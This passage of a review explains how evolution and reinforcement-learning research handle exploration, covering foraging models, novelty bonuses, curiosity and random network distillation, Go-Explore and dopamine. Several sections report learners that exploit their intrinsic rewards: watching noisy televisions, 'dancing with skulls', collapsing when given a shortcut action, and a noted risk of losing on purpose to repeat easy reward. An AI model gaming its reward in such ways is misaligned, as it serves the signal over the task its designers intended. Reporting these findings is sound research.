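A selected drive may also fail outside the environments that favoured it. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for rewards that would help programs solve small grid puzzles. Each candidate reward was based on four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and changing the state of a door or box. He selected one reward using two puzzles and tested it on a third. Its success rate on the third puzzle, averaged over training, was 46%, compared with 6% for a simple novelty bonus and 0.4% for the puzzle's own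 reward. A hand-designed reward that recognised the key and the locked door reached 77%.

Metoyer then added an action that immediately satisfied all the learner's built-in needs and gave it the reward for meeting them. On one of the original puzzles, average success fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that programs with no added drive achieved. The work is a single-author preprint about one kind of program, and it tested transfer on only one puzzle. Still, it gives a concrete reason to expect that a drive shaped in one environment could do harm in another that offers an easy way to satisfy it.

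### Goals for imperfectly informed animals

Economists have reached a similar conclusion. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people enjoy eating and sex when only descendants count in evolution. They show that an animal that fully understood the world would do best if it cared only about descendants, but an animal with imperfect information generally does better if it also values some of the actions that tend to produce them. One reason, which they take from the economist Arthur Robson, is that births are too few to learn from. They cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time.

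Selection can change what an animal likes much more easily than it can give the animal knowledge. A mutation can make an animal like carrots slightly more, and the change will spread if it helps, however complicated the reason. An inborn understanding of what vitamin A does in the body would require far more genetic change.

In the model of Samuelson and Swinkels, an animal accepts or rejects an option, such as a chance to eat. Its probability of success, meaning survival for long enough to reproduce, is p if it accepts and q if it rejects. The animal forms an imperfect estimate δ of the difference p − q. Accepting also gives it a built-in pleasure y, so it accepts when δ + y is above zero. The best value of y satisfies

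E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

This means the animal should be undecided only when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average. If its estimates are already right in such cases, the best y is zero.

Suppose p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the animal sees it exactly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the animal's impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1. When the options look equal, p averages 1/2, so accepting is better by 1/6 on average. The best y is 1/3. In this example, an animal with no built-in pleasure succeeds 50% of the time and one with the best y succeeds 52.5% of the time, while one that knew q would succeed 55.6% of the time.

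By the same reasoning, evolution would favour a liking for exploration if animals tend to undervalue exploring when the choice is close. This is plausible when the benefits come late. For example, an animal can't easily foresee that a stream it finds in spring will keep it alive in a summer drought. But the liking should make up only for benefits that the animal fails to anticipate. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that courtship needs no pleasure of its own if an animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it.

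The best value of y can also be negative. In another example, selection favours a built-in dislike of accepting because the animal overvalues accepting when the choice is close, even though its estimates of both options are right on average. The model can therefore explain fear as well as curiosity, and researchers can use it to predict one or the other only if they know which mistakes the animals would otherwise make.

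### When to leave a feeding place

An animal also has reason to leave a familiar feeding place because it is using up the food there. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out when it should go. Suppose a forager has gained g(t) after time t in a patch, with each further unit of food taking longer to find, and travel to the next patch takes time T. Its average rate of gain is g(t)/(t + T), which is highest when

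g′(t) = g(t)/(t + T)

The left side is the rate at which the forager is still finding food. The forager should leave when this rate falls to the average over the whole cycle, including travel. This result is called the marginal value theorem.

A patch with g(t) = 10t/(t + 2) holds 10 units of food in all. The condition becomes 20/(t + 2)² = 10t/[(t + 2)(t + T)], which simplifies to t² = 2T, so the best length of stay is √(2T).

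| Travel time | Best stay | Food gained per patch | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 0.56 |

The forager should leave half of the food behind when other patches are nearby, and a third when they are distant. An animal that considered only the next moment would stay much too long, because a nearly empty patch still provides some food and travelling provides none. But a learner that takes later reward into account can learn to leave at the right time without any liking for novelty.

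The theorem assumes that the forager already knows how good the rest of the habitat is, but a real animal has to find out. In this example, not knowing lowers the animal's average rate only slightly. If travel takes 2 but the animal stays for 4, which would be the best stay if travel took 8, its rate is 1.11 instead of 1.25, a loss of 11%. Leaving after 1 gives the same rate. Exploring is more worthwhile when patches differ greatly, because an animal that has seen only poor ones may miss much more.

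### Inherited differences in exploring

Selection can adjust how much animals explore only if differences in exploration are inherited. In fruit flies, for example, Marla Sokolowski found that some larvae, which she called rovers, travel further while feeding and leave patches of food more readily than others, which she called sitters. The two types move about the same amount when there is no food. She and her colleagues later traced the difference to a gene, now called *foraging*, that encodes an enzyme cells use in signalling.

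Neither type is always better. In laboratory populations, crowding favoured rovers over many generations, while low density favoured sitters. In a 2007 experiment with scarce food, Mark Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that each type did best when it was rare. This can preserve both types, because each loses its advantage as it becomes common.

In the roundworm *C. elegans*, changing one amino acid in the receptor NPR-1 affects how readily worms leave a patch of the bacteria they eat. Worms with the more active form of the receptor tend to feed alone and stay on the patch, while those with the less active form gather in groups and leave more often. But the gene also changes how worms respond to oxygen and carbon dioxide, so some may leave to escape bad air rather than to search. The more active form also appears to have arisen in laboratory worms, not in the wild. The worms show that a small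 genetic change can alter exploratory behaviour, but the flies are better evidence that selection can maintain such differences. Neither case shows that the more mobile animals find new things rewarding.

### When selection favours caution

Danger changes how much exploration selection should favour. Suppose an animal can expect V more offspring if it stays where it is. A trip would raise this number by G if the animal survives, but kills it with probability m. The trip is worth making if (1 − m)(V + G) > V, which means that

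m < G/(V + G)

If V is 10 and G is 1, the animal should accept up to about a 9% risk of death. If V is only 1, because the animal is close to starving, it should accept up to 50%. Colin Clark called this the asset-protection principle: an animal with better prospects should take fewer risks because it has more to lose. This fits the finding that hunger makes animals more willing to explore. A short remaining life or a fast-changing world also favours caution, because both reduce G.

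Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that evolution is likely to have made people especially fearful of dangers they can't safely evaluate through experience. A lineage that met many such dangers could therefore evolve a reward function that penalises unfamiliar things.

Selection also favours less exploration when there is little to find out. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik notes that chickens have elaborate but narrow abilities from birth and mature quickly. She argues that this suits predictable environments, while variable ones favour a longer period of learning.

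### Childhood as a protected period of search

Exploring is safer when someone else feeds and guards the explorer, and what an animal learns early in life can be useful for the longest time. Gopnik argues that childhood evolved partly for these reasons. Children explore widely while adults look after them, and later use what they learned to pursue goals efficiently. Computer scientists often use a similar sequence called simulated annealing, in which a program first makes large random changes to a solution and then gradually shifts to small improvements. This keeps the program from settling too early on a solution that is better than similar ones but worse than a very different one.

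Human childhood is long and takes a lot of energy. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about the age of seven, but children in foraging societies don't do so until at least fifteen. A four-year-old's brain uses more than 60% of the body's energy at rest, compared with around 20% in adults. Gopnik takes these demands as a sign that a long childhood has some benefit. Across birds, mammals and even insects, species with longer immaturity and more parental care tend to have relatively larger brains and to rely more on learning. Among cabbage white butterflies, individuals that rely more on learning develop more slowly and have fewer young.

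Young animals often explore more than adults. When researchers gave wild spotted hyenas a puzzle box, the juveniles were less wary, more persistent and more varied in what they tried. Young rats choose to approach a cue that predicts a shock over one that predicts nothing, especially when their mother is present, while adults do the opposite. The mother's effect is what the idea of protected exploration predicts, and researchers have found a similar pattern in preschool children.

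Gopnik's laboratory also compared children with adults on the same tasks. In one, a machine lit up when participants put certain blocks on it. Some participants saw evidence that single blocks worked, and others saw evidence that only combinations did. Everyone then saw an ambiguous result with new blocks and tried to activate the machine. Children and adults did equally well when single blocks worked, but children did much better when combinations were needed, which both groups had initially thought less likely. The researchers later found the same pattern in low-income families in Peru.

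In another task, some blocks brought rewards and others brought losses, depending on a combination of two features. For example, black striped blocks might bring losses while black spotted ones brought rewards. After a single loss, adults tended to avoid every block that shared one feature, such as all the black ones, so they never discovered the real rule. Preschoolers kept trying all the blocks and learned it, avoiding the kind of trap that adults fell into in Rich and Gureckis's beehive experiment.

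A long childhood has rival explanations. It might be a by-product of a longer life, or large brains might take longer to grow. Some researchers argue that children need the time to learn particular skills, such as hunting, or to learn how to deal with several carers. None of these accounts predicts that children should search more widely than adults, so the laboratory results give some support to Gopnik's explanation.

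However, adults may search less widely because they know more. Single causes may be much more common than combinations in everyday life, and if so, an adult who has learned this is usually right to need strong evidence before believing that a combination is responsible. A learner whose abilities never changed would also become harder to persuade as it gained experience, even without an evolved shift from exploring to exploiting. The preschoolers who kept trying blocks despite the losses might also have been impulsive, or have cared less about losing.

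Results from adolescents are some evidence against a simple effect of experience. Adolescents resembled adults on tasks about machines. But when explaining people's actions, they were more willing than younger schoolchildren to accept an unlikely explanation that fitted the evidence, although they had presumably had more experience of people. This suggests a renewed period of social exploration, and it means that exploration doesn't decline steadily from infancy to adulthood.

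Gopnik acknowledges that adults do better than children on most laboratory tasks and may explore more widely in some situations. Young children are better than older ones at imagining new uses for a tool, but they are worse than adults at making a useful new tool, which also requires choosing one idea and carrying it out.

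## How artificial learners are rewarded for novelty

Singh and colleagues tried tens of thousands of reward functions to find ones that made their simulated animals explore well. Engineers usually choose a measure of unfamiliarity by hand instead, compute it after each action and add it to the reward for the task. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes the main approach as a weighted sum of the intrinsic reward, for novelty, and the extrinsic reward, for the task. The weights determine how much task reward a learner will give up to see something new.

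### Counting visits

The simplest bonus depends on a count. When a learner reaches a state s that it has visited N(s) times, it receives

r + β/√N(s)

where r is the extrinsic reward and β sets the size of the bonus. The square root comes from statistics. The uncertainty of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the bonus roughly follows how wrong the learner's estimate could still be.

Suppose β is 1 and the learner can choose directly between two states. The familiar state gives a reward of 0.5 and has had 100 visits, so it scores 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The other gives no reward but has had only one visit, so it scores 1.0. The learner chooses the unrewarding state, whose score falls to 0.71 after its second visit and 0.58 after its third. The learner then returns to the familiar state, whose bonus also shrinks with each visit. After a total of 168 visits, the familiar state's score is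 very slightly lower than the unrewarding state's, so the learner tries the unrewarding state once more. This fourth visit lowers that state's score to 0.5. The familiar state will always score more than 0.5, so the learner never goes back. Under the upper-confidence rule, it would eventually go back, because that rule's bonus grows for neglected options.

In longer tasks, states that lead to a novelty bonus gain value, just as states that lead to food do. A learner can therefore head for a distant place because little-visited states lie beyond it.

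How fast the bonus shrinks also matters. If it were β/N, the familiar state's bonus after 100 visits would be 0.01 instead of 0.1. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng that no method with a bonus that shrinks this fast can guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the learner explores too little.

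Counting visits to each state fails when states hardly ever repeat. A screen from an Atari video game has 210 × 160 pixels, and two screens seldom match in every pixel. Almost every screen would have a count of zero, so the counts would not help the learner decide where to go.

### Pseudo-counts for worlds too large to count

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with an estimate from a density model, which learns how probable each screen is. If training the model on a screen once more sharply raises that screen's probability, the earlier training included few screens like it.

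Let ρ be the probability that the model gives a screen just before the learner sees it, and ρ′ the probability just after. If the model worked like a table of counts, in which this screen made up N̂ of n̂ observations, then

ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving these equations gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

For example, if one sighting of a screen raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 1.9. If a sighting of another screen raises its probability only from 0.02 to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. The model assigns both screens the same probability beforehand, but its estimate for the second is based on much more evidence. A screen that the learner has never seen can also have a pseudo-count above zero if the learner has seen similar ones.

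The researchers tested the method on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. Their program waited for 250,000 frames, moved the chicken upwards for the next 250,000, and then repeated both stages. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was close to zero the first time and then grew roughly in proportion to the true count, though it was only a fraction of that count.

Learners then received a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the pseudo-count. The bonus is 0.5 for an entirely new screen, about 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 at 100. The hardest test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player crosses rooms full of traps and uses keys to open doors. Most earlier programs had averaged close to zero points. With the bonus, the learner consistently got through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points.

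A pseudo-count depends on which screens the density model treats as similar, and these may not be the ones that are similar for the task. For example, a screen with a key may differ from one without it by only a few pixels. Bellemare and colleagues note that their density model learned much faster than the network that estimated values. A bonus could therefore shrink before the learner had changed its behaviour in response.

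According to *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), the theory also requires the density model to learn more and more slowly. Suppose instead that the model always moved its probability for a screen 1% of the way towards 1 each time the screen appeared. The pseudo-count would then be 99 times the screen's probability before the update. A screen that makes up 2% of everything the learner sees would keep a pseudo-count of about 2, so its bonus would never fade.

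### Prediction error as a reward

Another family of methods rewards surprise. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a learner could train a model to predict the result of its actions and receive the model's error as a reward. As the model improves, the error falls and the learner moves on to something it can't yet predict.

Rewarding a learner for errors in predicting pixels can draw its attention to irrelevant motion. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No practical model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the learner keeps watching the leaves.

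Their solution was to predict only what relates to the learner's actions. One network turns each image into a short list of numbers, called features. A second network receives the features from before and after an action and guesses which action the learner took. Training the two together makes the first network keep whatever helps to identify the action and gives it no reason to keep anything else, such as leaves. A third network predicts the next features, φ(s′), from the current features and the action. If φ̂(s′) is this prediction, the intrinsic reward is

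(η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where η sets its size and the double bars measure the distance between the prediction and the result.

Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms based on the game *Doom*, where the game gave a reward only for finding a vest. From the farthest room, the shortest route to the vest takes about 350 steps. Learners needed far fewer interactions to succeed with the curiosity reward than without it. In *Super Mario Bros.*, learners trained on curiosity alone crossed a substantial part of the first level, which helped them explore later levels faster.

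However, the method is designed to ignore only randomness that doesn't affect the learner. On a slippery floor, for example, each step might or might not carry the learner through a doorway. The features will include the learner's position because it is clearly related to the learner's actions, so the prediction error will stay high at every doorway.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, avoided this problem by having the learner predict something that contains no randomness. A neural network with fixed random weights, called the target network, turns each screen into a list of numbers that are arbitrary but always the same for the same screen. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers from the screens the learner visits. The bonus for a screen is the predictor's squared error on it.

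The learner computes its novelty bonus as a prediction error. Neural networks usually make smaller errors on inputs like those they have trained on, so the bonus is small for familiar screens and large for unfamiliar ones.

The predictor could in principle learn to copy the target network on every possible screen, and then no state would earn a bonus. The researchers tested for this by training predictors on images of handwritten digits, with many zeros and varying numbers of another digit, and measuring the error on new images of that other digit. The error fell as the number of training examples of that digit rose, so the predictor hadn't learned to copy the target everywhere.

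Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error. The learner may have seen too few examples, the outcome may be random, the model may lack information or be too simple, or training may have failed to find a good model. Only the first is a good reason to explore. Using the output of a fixed network as the prediction target removes the randomness, and a predictor of similar design is powerful enough to match that output.

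Learners that received this bonus but not the game's score consistently found more than half of the rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The best learners that received both often found 22 of the 24 rooms. In another game, *Pitfall!*, learners using the method found no positive reward.

The bonus also failed when a plan required the learner to pass up immediate rewards. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. The last room is behind two locked doors, so the player must save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, even though opening them brings an immediate reward. The bonus was too small to make up for that loss, and learners rarely found the right plan by chance.

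*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two other weaknesses. The method works only if the engineer initialises the random network properly, and the bonus disappears as the predictor learns to generalise well. Two equally unfamiliar states may also earn different bonuses because of chance properties of the networks. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the bonus more consistent by drawing the target's outputs from a probability distribution and correcting the bonus statistically.

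### Why some learners keep watching the noisy television

Rewarding prediction error can trap a learner even in a game that contains no television. In Burda and colleagues' experiments, the game sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, so a learner near the edge of a room could not know whether its next step would take it into the next room. Learners that received a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen ended up moving back and forth between two rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. They averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for learners with the same basic algorithm and no bonus, and 8,152 for those with random network distillation.

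A random network helps here because both rooms soon become familiar, no matter how unpredictable the crossing is. It may not help when the images never repeat. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a test in a three-dimensional maze where the learner carried a noisy television and could watch it at any time. Under random network distillation, watching earned a higher bonus than any other action. Only a version that also measured how novel each surprise was did better than a learner with no bonus, and by a small margin (0.9 against 0.85).

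Pathak and colleagues point out that visit counts have the same weakness, because every frame of television static is a new state. But if a world has only a few states and the learner moves among them at random, the counts rise and the bonus fades. The table gives the expected behaviour of each bonus.

| Bonus | Random images that never repeat | Random moves among a few states | Predictable states, visited often |
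|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | Stays high | Fades | Fades |
| Prediction error | Stays high | Stays high | Fades |
| Random network distillation | Can stay high | Fades | Fades |
| Information gain or learning progress | Fades | Fades | Fades |

A learner can be rewarded for learning progress, which is the fall in its prediction error after it receives new data. Suppose the error in a new room falls from 10 to 6, then to 4 and 3, while the error for a television stays at 8. A learner rewarded for its error would leave the room for the television after one visit. One rewarded for progress would earn 4, 2 and 1 in the room and nothing from the television, and would leave the room once it had nothing more to learn there.

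Information gain fades in a similar way, but computing it exactly is often impractical with a complex model. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of density models, information gain never exceeds 1/N̂. Their bonus shrinks more slowly, as 1/√N̂, so a learner given this bonus should explore at least as much as one rewarded for information gain.

Learning progress has been hard to use with images. The program has to compare a large model before and after each piece of training, and random errors can fall even when the model has learned nothing. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that there was no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes a new method to monitor it, but still describes reliable exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

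Another approach is to estimate how much of the prediction error comes from randomness and leave that part out of the reward. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested this in small grid worlds, where one action filled about half of the learner's next observation with random numbers. Learners with this correction explored about as well as those rewarded for the whole error when there was no noise. When noise was present, the uncorrected learners visited far fewer states, while the corrected ones were almost unaffected.

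Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that every information-based reward has some trap of this kind. For example, a learner rewarded for having many predictable options might flip a switch with many settings indefinitely. He doubts that a better reward can solve the problem and suggests limiting the learner's energy, so that it must regularly stop to find more. He proposes experiments on this but doesn't report results.

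### Six rewards compared across many worlds

The evidence for most of these methods comes from a few games, which may happen to suit them. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) instead generated many small worlds and ran the same kind of learner in each with different intrinsic rewards. A typical world had 100 states, 64 in four rooms and the rest in branching corridors. Some worlds had a "sink" room that was easy to enter and hard to escape. Some had a "source" room with 50 extra exits, and others had a room where actions led to a random neighbouring state.

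The learner counted the results of its actions, used the counts to estimate the probabilities of moving between states, and planned from those estimates. Its reward was one of six quantities. Novelty was −log p(s), where p(s) is the share of its time the learner had spent in state s. Surprise was −log p(s′|s,a), where p(s′|s,a) is the probability the learner had given to reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. Information gain was the change in its estimates. The other three were empowerment, which favours states with many predictable options; a combination of surprise and the variety of the learner's choices; and a reward for reaching states that are hard to reach from elsewhere.

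In the long run, a learner that spreads its time evenly over 100 states earns an average novelty reward of about 6.6 bits per step, while one that moves evenly among four states earns 2. A far-sighted learner rewarded for novelty therefore keeps moving around the whole world. Surprise falls to zero for a predictable action, but an action that leads at random to one of four states keeps earning 2 bits on average, however well the learner knows the odds. Information gain falls to zero for all actions, including random ones.

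The simulations showed the same pattern. In worlds with all the room types, novelty-seekers soon visited states almost equally often. Surprise-seekers came to spend much of their time in the random room. Learners that sought information gain explored efficiently at first, then drifted towards random behaviour because their actions no longer brought any reward.

The researchers scored the learners on how quickly they discovered all the states, how accurately they modelled the world and how evenly they visited the states. Across 135 types of world, information gain was best on average for discovery and modelling, and novelty was best for even visiting. But the ranking depended heavily on the type of world. In one test, novelty was among the best rewards when the states formed a line and among the worst when they formed a branching tree, because novelty-seekers tended to ignore untried side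 branches. Novelty did better when many actions led back to a sink state, because learners that sought information or surprise tried every action and so kept returning to it.

Empowerment did badly throughout. The learner did not know at first where untried actions would lead, so unexplored regions seemed to offer little control and it stayed in places it knew. This is another way an objective can make a learner appear to prefer the familiar. The researchers note that most work on empowerment gives the learner an accurate model from the start, so the result shows only that empowerment is a poor guide to unknown places.

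They then combined the two best rewards:

α × information gain + (1 − α) × novelty

Learners that combined information gain and novelty, with α at 0.5 or 0.75, came close to the best result on all three goals in almost every type of world. The combination with α at 0.75 also did well when the learners had to find an extrinsic reward. Information gain alone was better when that reward was present from the start, or when it appeared later and the learner was told where. Novelty alone was better when the reward appeared later without notice, because by then the information-seekers had little reason to prefer one place over another.

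"Close to the best" here means close to the best of the six rewards tested, since Gruaz and colleagues scaled the scores so that the best of the six counted as zero. There may be much better ways to explore. The learners also planned efficiently and had perfect memory, and the researchers tuned how random their choices were separately for each reward and type of world. The random room contained only a few states, which novelty-seekers soon got to know. A television with endless new images would have been a harder test for the combined reward, because the novelty part of that reward would never fade.

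The study also found that when a learner moved at random, the signals for surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87 during learning. Learners that pursued one signal nevertheless ended up behaving very differently from those that pursued the other, so experimenters cannot assume that correlated signals lead to similar behavior.

### Returning first and exploring afterwards

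A novelty bonus that fades can leave a learner unable to finish exploring an area. Suppose it explores the first half of a long corridor, then leaves to explore somewhere else. By the time it finishes there, the first half of the corridor no longer earns much of a bonus. If the learner is a neural network, it may also have forgotten how to get back to where it stopped.

Random choices also make it harder for a learner to return to a place it has already reached. Suppose it knows a route of 100 steps, has two actions at each step and chooses at random 5% of the time. If any wrong action sends it back to the start, it will reach the end on only about 8% of attempts.

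*Go-Explore* (2019) describes a method that separates returning to known situations from exploring beyond them. The program keeps an archive of situations it has reached, treating similar screens as one, and stores a way back to each. It picks a situation, returns to it without exploring on the way, and takes random actions from there. It adds any new situations to the archive and repeats the process. In the original version, the program returned by loading a saved copy of the game.

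A learner choosing at random needs about a million attempts to complete the 20-step path to food. If it could reload the furthest point it had reached, it would need about two tries per step, or 40 in all.

This first phase produces a sequence of actions that works in one copy of the game, where the program can undo any accident. A second phase trains a policy to achieve the same result reliably when the game includes randomness. Animals and most robots can't restore the world to a saved state, so they could not use the original method. *First return, then explore* (2020) includes a version that learns a policy for playing its way back to remembered situations, so it doesn't need saved copies.

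### Dropping the objective

Novelty search is a more radical change because it ignores the task while it searches. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced it in 2008 to evolve programs, such as controllers for a robot in a maze. An ordinary evolutionary search would keep the controllers that bring the robot nearest to the exit, but in a maze with misleading dead ends, those controllers may leave it stuck behind a wall right beside the exit. Oudeyer's baby has the same problem when it reaches for the sweets from the foot of the furniture.

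In novelty search, the experimenter describes each robot's behaviour in some simple way, such as the place where it finished. A controller's score is the average distance from that place to the k most similar results, among current robots and an archive of earlier ones:

novelty(x) = (1/k) Σ distance(x, xᵢ)

If k is 2 and a robot finishes 1 metre and 3 metres from its two nearest neighbours, it scores the average, 2. A robot that finishes 0.1 and 0.3 metres from its neighbours scores 0.2, even if it is next to the exit. The program keeps the controllers with high scores and varies them to make the next generation. Once robots have filled the easy dead ends, only those that get further can score well, and eventually one reaches the exit. The experimenter uses the objective only to check whether a robot has done so.

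A count bonus affects what one learner does during its life, while novelty search selects whole controllers, which need not be rewarded for novelty as they learn. Novelty search also depends on how the experimenter describes behaviour. Describing a robot's behaviour by where it finishes works well in a closed maze because the number of finishing places is limited. In an open field, robots could keep finishing in new places forever without coming near the goal. If the description included every wheel movement, almost any controller would count as new.

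### The scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*

For several years, researchers used *Montezuma's Revenge* as the main test of exploration methods. Burda and colleagues use an average human score of 4,753 for comparison.

| Method | Mean score | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-counts (Bellemare and colleagues, 2016) | 3,700, as cited by Burda and colleagues | 6,600 |
| Random network distillation (Burda and colleagues, 2018) | 8,152 | 17,500 |
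| *Go-Explore* without knowledge of the game (2019) | 43,763 | |
| *Go-Explore* with knowledge of the game (2019) | 666,474 | Over 18 million |

These historical results aren't a fair comparison. Bellemare and colleagues' best run reached its score after 100 million frames, while Burda and colleagues' main experiments used almost 2 billion. *Go-Explore* could reload saved games while it searched, and it achieved its higher mean score after its designers specified which features of the game mattered. The later *First return, then explore* reports that the method can substantially exceed the human world record of 1.2 million.

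*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm on Atari games to isolate the effect of the bonus. The newer bonuses did not significantly improve scores on *Montezuma's Revenge* or the other hard games. Some of the apparent progress between 2016 and 2018 may therefore have come from better learning algorithms and more training.

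Scores on this game have reached the millions, so further gains would show little, but the method that achieved them relied on saved copies and some prior knowledge. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have continued to work on the weaknesses of the bonuses. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* addresses inconsistent bonuses, *Beyond Noisy-TVs* addresses distraction by noise, and Belikov still counts noise and controllable toys among the unsolved traps.

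### When the bonus distorts the final behaviour

A learner with a novelty bonus maximises the sum of the task reward and the bonus, so the policy it learns may not be the best one for the task. Suppose a learner gets 2 bits of surprise per step forever in a room where events are random, and each bit adds 0.3 to its reward. Staying there brings 0.6 per step, so the learner will prefer the room to food worth 0.5 per step. It would choose the food only if each bit added less than 0.25.

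Burda and colleagues saw a milder distortion that they called "dancing with skulls". When their learners had collected all the rewards they could reliably get in *Montezuma's Revenge*, they often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull, stepping between laser gates, and climbing on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that these dangerous situations stayed novel because they were hard to reach and survive, and therefore rare in the learners' experience. Because animals have only one life, evolution would almost certainly have curbed such a drive in them.

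Time spent on novelty can reduce a learner's reward even when there is no trap. Ali Taïga and colleagues found that bonuses could lower scores on games that need little exploration, sometimes below those of ε-greedy learners.

The simplest remedy is to let the novelty bonus decay. Count bonuses shrink without any adjustment, and an engineer can reduce the weight of other bonuses on a schedule. The learner may settle before finding the main reward if the weight falls too early, and it wastes time on novelty if the weight falls too late. Decay also leaves the learner poorly prepared for changes in its environment. A bonus that recovers after each visit, like the one for Singh and colleagues' simulated birds, avoids this problem, but the learner never stops exploring.

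Another remedy is to estimate the value of intrinsic and extrinsic reward separately. Burda and colleagues trained one estimate for each and added them together:

V = V_extrinsic + V_intrinsic

This allowed them to treat the end of a game differently for intrinsic and extrinsic reward. A player attempting a difficult jump towards a possible secret room would be too cautious if she could earn no intrinsic reward after a "game over", even though she can start again and keep exploring. The researchers therefore counted intrinsic reward from later games too. They did not count extrinsic reward from later games, because a learner might then collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat the cycle forever.

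Separate estimates also allowed a different discount factor for each kind of reward. Raising the discount factor for extrinsic reward from 0.99 to 0.999 made the learners do much better, but raising the one for intrinsic reward as well made them do worse. Using two estimates brought no benefit by itself. When both kinds of reward stopped at the end of each game, a single estimate worked slightly better.

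Adding the estimates together still trains one policy on both rewards, so it didn't stop the learners from dancing with skulls. *When should agents explore?* (2021) describes a learner with a separate set of Q-values for intrinsic reward, which it can follow during periods of exploration and ignore at other times. An engineer could then switch off the search for novelty after training. Q-learning suits this arrangement because its update doesn't depend on what the learner does next, so a learner can use trips made in search of novelty to learn how to get food.

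## How novelty drives choices in humans and other animals

To find out whether animals have anything like the novelty bonus that engineers write into some programs, neuroscientists look for brain signals that respond to new things and test whether those signals affect what an animal chooses. Much of this work concerns dopamine, a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release into regions involved in learning and movement.

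### Dopamine and the exploration bonus

In the mid-1990s, researchers noticed that short bursts of dopamine activity closely match the prediction error in reinforcement learning, which is the gap between what a learner expected and what it got or can now expect (the bracketed term in the Q-learning update). An unexpected drop of juice makes a monkey's dopamine neurons fire more, while a fully expected drop has little effect.

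New things don't fit this account easily. As Barto and colleagues explain, dopamine neurons also respond to sudden lights and sounds that have never come with a reward, and these responses tend to disappear with repetition. Kakade and Dayan (2002), in *Dopamine*, suggested that the neurons combine information about reward with bonuses, including an exploration bonus for novelty. If V(s) is the value of a state and b(s′) is the bonus for the next state, the prediction error becomes

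δ = r + b(s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)

If an unfamiliar light comes on when an animal expects nothing, the reward r and both values are 0. A novelty bonus of 0.5 then produces a prediction error of 0.5, the same as for an unexpected half unit of food. The animal raises its estimate of the value of whatever led to the light. As the light becomes familiar, the bonus shrinks, and so does the dopamine response.

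The equation also predicts that if a familiar tone always comes before a new picture, the value of the tone should rise towards 0.5. The tone then causes a positive prediction error, and the picture causes almost none because the animal already expects the bonus of 0.5. Brain imaging gives some support for this. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity-driven exploration*, cite evidence that the human midbrain becomes active in anticipation of new stimuli. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes a study in which the midbrain responded to new stimuli only when people did not expect them. It also describes an earlier study in which the midbrain responded to new stimuli but not to rare or unpleasant ones, which suggests that it does not respond to just anything striking.

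A novelty bonus can distort behaviour, as it did in the programs that kept jumping over skulls in *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Dopamine Bonuses*, an earlier conference paper by Kakade and Dayan, also considered "shaping" bonuses, which avoid this problem. A shaping bonus rewards the learner for entering a state and takes the same amount away when it leaves, apart from discounting. If entering a new room adds 0.5, leaving it subtracts 0.5, so the learner gains nothing by going in and out. A signal like this would rise when the animal met something new and then dip below its usual level.

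### What a new picture is worth

In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008) tested whether a novelty bonus affects people's choices. Fifteen adults lay in a brain scanner and chose repeatedly among four landscape photographs. Each photograph paid £1 with a fixed probability, about one third on average, and otherwise nothing. The researchers replaced each photograph with a new one after about 20 trials, so participants regularly had to learn about new options.

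Before the scan, participants saw half of the 64 photographs eight times each but learned nothing about how much each one would pay. When a familiar photograph first appeared in the task, its payoff was therefore as uncertain as that of a new one. Both kinds also paid the same on average, so someone who wanted only money had no reason to prefer either.

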